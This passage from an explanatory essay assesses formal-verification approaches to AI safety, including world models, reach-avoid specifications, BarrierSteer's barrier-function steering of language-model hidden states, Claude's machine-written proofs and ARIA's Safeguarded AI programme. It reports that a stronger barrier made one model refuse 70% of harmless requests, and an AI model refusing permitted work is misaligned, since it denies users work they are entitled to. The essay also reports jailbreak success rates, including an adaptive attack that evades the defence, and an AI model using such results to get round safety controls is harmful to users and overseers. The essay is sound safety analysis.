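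One commenter on Dickson's essay objects that Dickson argues against a broader claim than the proposal makes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine that rejects a fixed list of sequences doesn't need a model of the human body. But Dickson's objection does apply to another of their examples, an AI system that verifies whether any given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a chosen bound.

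Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds answers that someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. Even so, explicit assumptions are useful because other people can examine them and a monitor can check some of them during operation.

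Their other defence is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every action the verifier would approve.

The guarantee can also allow for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least

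(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance of failure at each step, ε, is one in 10,000, the chance of staying safe is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000. Supporters therefore favour short periods of operation, after which the system must pass verification again or hand over to a backup. But someone still has to justify the value of ε.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they do not have to verify arbitrary ones. The docking team did this on a small scale when it chose small networks and a square target. The strategy suits machines that people build, but not viruses or voters, which nobody can redesign to make verification easier.

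### Writing down what is acceptable

Supporters propose to specify which states a system must not enter in a particular setting, and to define its task separately, rather than formalise everything people value. The result is a reach-avoid specification. For an electricity grid, the unsafe set could include every state in which a line is overloaded.

A specification can also be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can define safety for a self-driving car even if they cannot define what it means for its vision network to recognise objects correctly. The proof then has to account for the network's mistakes.

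For a chatbot, the unsafe set would have to contain harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable proxy for harm may work well until a capable system optimises against it. Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation, since even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

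Specifications can also be hard to write for ordinary software. Another comment on Dickson's essay gives the example of requiring that a program's normal requests never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. To specify this, someone would have to describe every system the program might contact, including bugs that nobody has found. By contrast, a specification can state exactly that the program never writes outside its allotted memory. Forbidding all outside effects is also easy to specify, but it makes the program useless.

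Supporters concede much of this. They recommend the approach for electricity grids, supply chains and research processes, and do not consider it promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. This narrower scope makes the claim about specifications much more plausible, but it excludes some of the most widely used AI systems. Supporters hope to widen the scope by building many narrow applications, and to use these to protect critical infrastructure from AI systems without such guarantees.

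### Barrier functions inside a language model

Some researchers have nevertheless applied barrier functions to chatbots. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, every layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) treat the hidden state at one layer as the state of a dynamical system and use control barrier functions to correct it while the model writes.

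To define their safe set, they collected responses labelled safe or unsafe and trained small networks to tell the corresponding hidden states apart. A hidden state h belongs to the safe set if b(h) is at least zero for every network. Since each label applies to a whole response, even the harmless opening words of an unsafe response count as unsafe in training.

The safe set is therefore defined by which hidden states the trained networks classify as safe, not by what the text means or what a reader might do with it. In the terms of Dalrymple and colleagues, the method has no world model, so it gives no information about outcomes.

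When a hidden state is about to leave the set, the method replaces the model's change in hidden state with the nearest change u that satisfies

∇b(h)·u + α·b(h) ≥ 0

where ∇b is the slope of b and α sets the strength of the correction. This is the same kind of correction that a safety filter makes to a robot's action. The accompanying theorem assumes that, over one step, the hidden state moves as u directs. But the model then picks a token and computes its next hidden state from all the text so far, so the theorem does not prove that a whole response stays in the safe set. The guaranteed correction can also be slow. At α = 0.01, the value used in the main tests, a state that is already outside the set has to lose only 1% of its violation per token, so halving the violation could take about 69 tokens.

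The team tested four models on harmful requests that had not appeared in training. They had also used nine of the attack methods to produce training data, but they used a tenth, which adapts to the defence, only in the tests. The table shows the share of attacks that an automated classifier judged to have produced harmful text.

| Model | Nine known methods: before | After | Adaptive attack: before | After |
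|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

This is a strong defence against the known methods, but the adaptive attack still often worked. Either the safe set contained hidden states that lead to harmful text, or the correction failed to keep the model inside the set.

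A stronger correction helped but made the model much less useful. With α = 0.3, the adaptive attack succeeded against Qwen only 1.3% of the time, but Qwen refused 70% of harmless requests, up from 28%, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 44%. Even at α = 0.01, its score on a mathematics test fell from 25% to 13%.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on whether the learned barriers capture the intended property, and that it concerns hidden states, not worst-case text. The evidence that BarrierSteer makes a chatbot safer therefore comes from testing, the kind of evidence guaranteed safe AI is meant to improve on.

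### Machine-written proofs

The claim that verification is feasible has gained the most support since 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of the expert work that verification requires, with a small, separate program checking the AI's proofs. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with theorem proving, but predicted that it would provide major help with verifying safety against the most serious threats only once it reached superintelligence, if at all. He expected modelling and specification to remain the main obstacles.

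Theorem proving has advanced quickly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The company Theorem collaborated on the project. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, notes that formal verification had until then been too expensive for almost everyone.

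The proofs cover 239 entry points into these libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any input under 64 MB, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the specifications came from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. The project converted these tests automatically into formal statements. During the project, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, so proof had a practical advantage over testing here.

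These results are strong evidence that checking software is feasible, but they provide little evidence about the other claims. "Does not crash" is easy to specify and means the same thing for every library. A library that returned a wrong answer without failing any internal check would still satisfy it. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code meets its published standard, but this was possible because people had already written down what the code should do, and no such standard defines harmful advice.

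Software is also unusually easy to model. A processor's designers specify what each instruction does, so a model of a running program can be nearly exact, apart from hardware faults. Nobody has an equally exact description of the wind around a drone or the people near a robot.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software but does not think it can replace other work on AI safety. Ordinary software is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned systems. A user can also turn a tool into an agent just by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and connecting its answers to a robot.

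Dickson adds that a correct proof is useful only if people know which system it describes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the system that answers is the one the proof covers. Supporters suggest cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a system, but these work only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple launched a research programme based on these ideas at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its original plan, published in 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

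Nora Ammann, another author of the proposal, has since taken over as the programme's director, Dalrymple has become an adviser, and the programme has changed course. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the new course. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

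ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software acts on physical processes. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects instead. Projects from the first round continue to their scheduled end.

The stated reasons do not include any failure of certificates. Ammann lists reach-avoid supermartingales and control barrier functions among the certificates that the new tools should handle, and hopes to move on to physical systems as the tools mature. But the programme ends in 2027, and the cancelled round would have tested guarantees on physical systems, where critics doubt world models most. Cybersecurity is a more urgent problem, and its models and specifications are easier to get right.

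Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will still have to examine. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find mistakes in a specification, for example by showing them edge cases and counterexamples.
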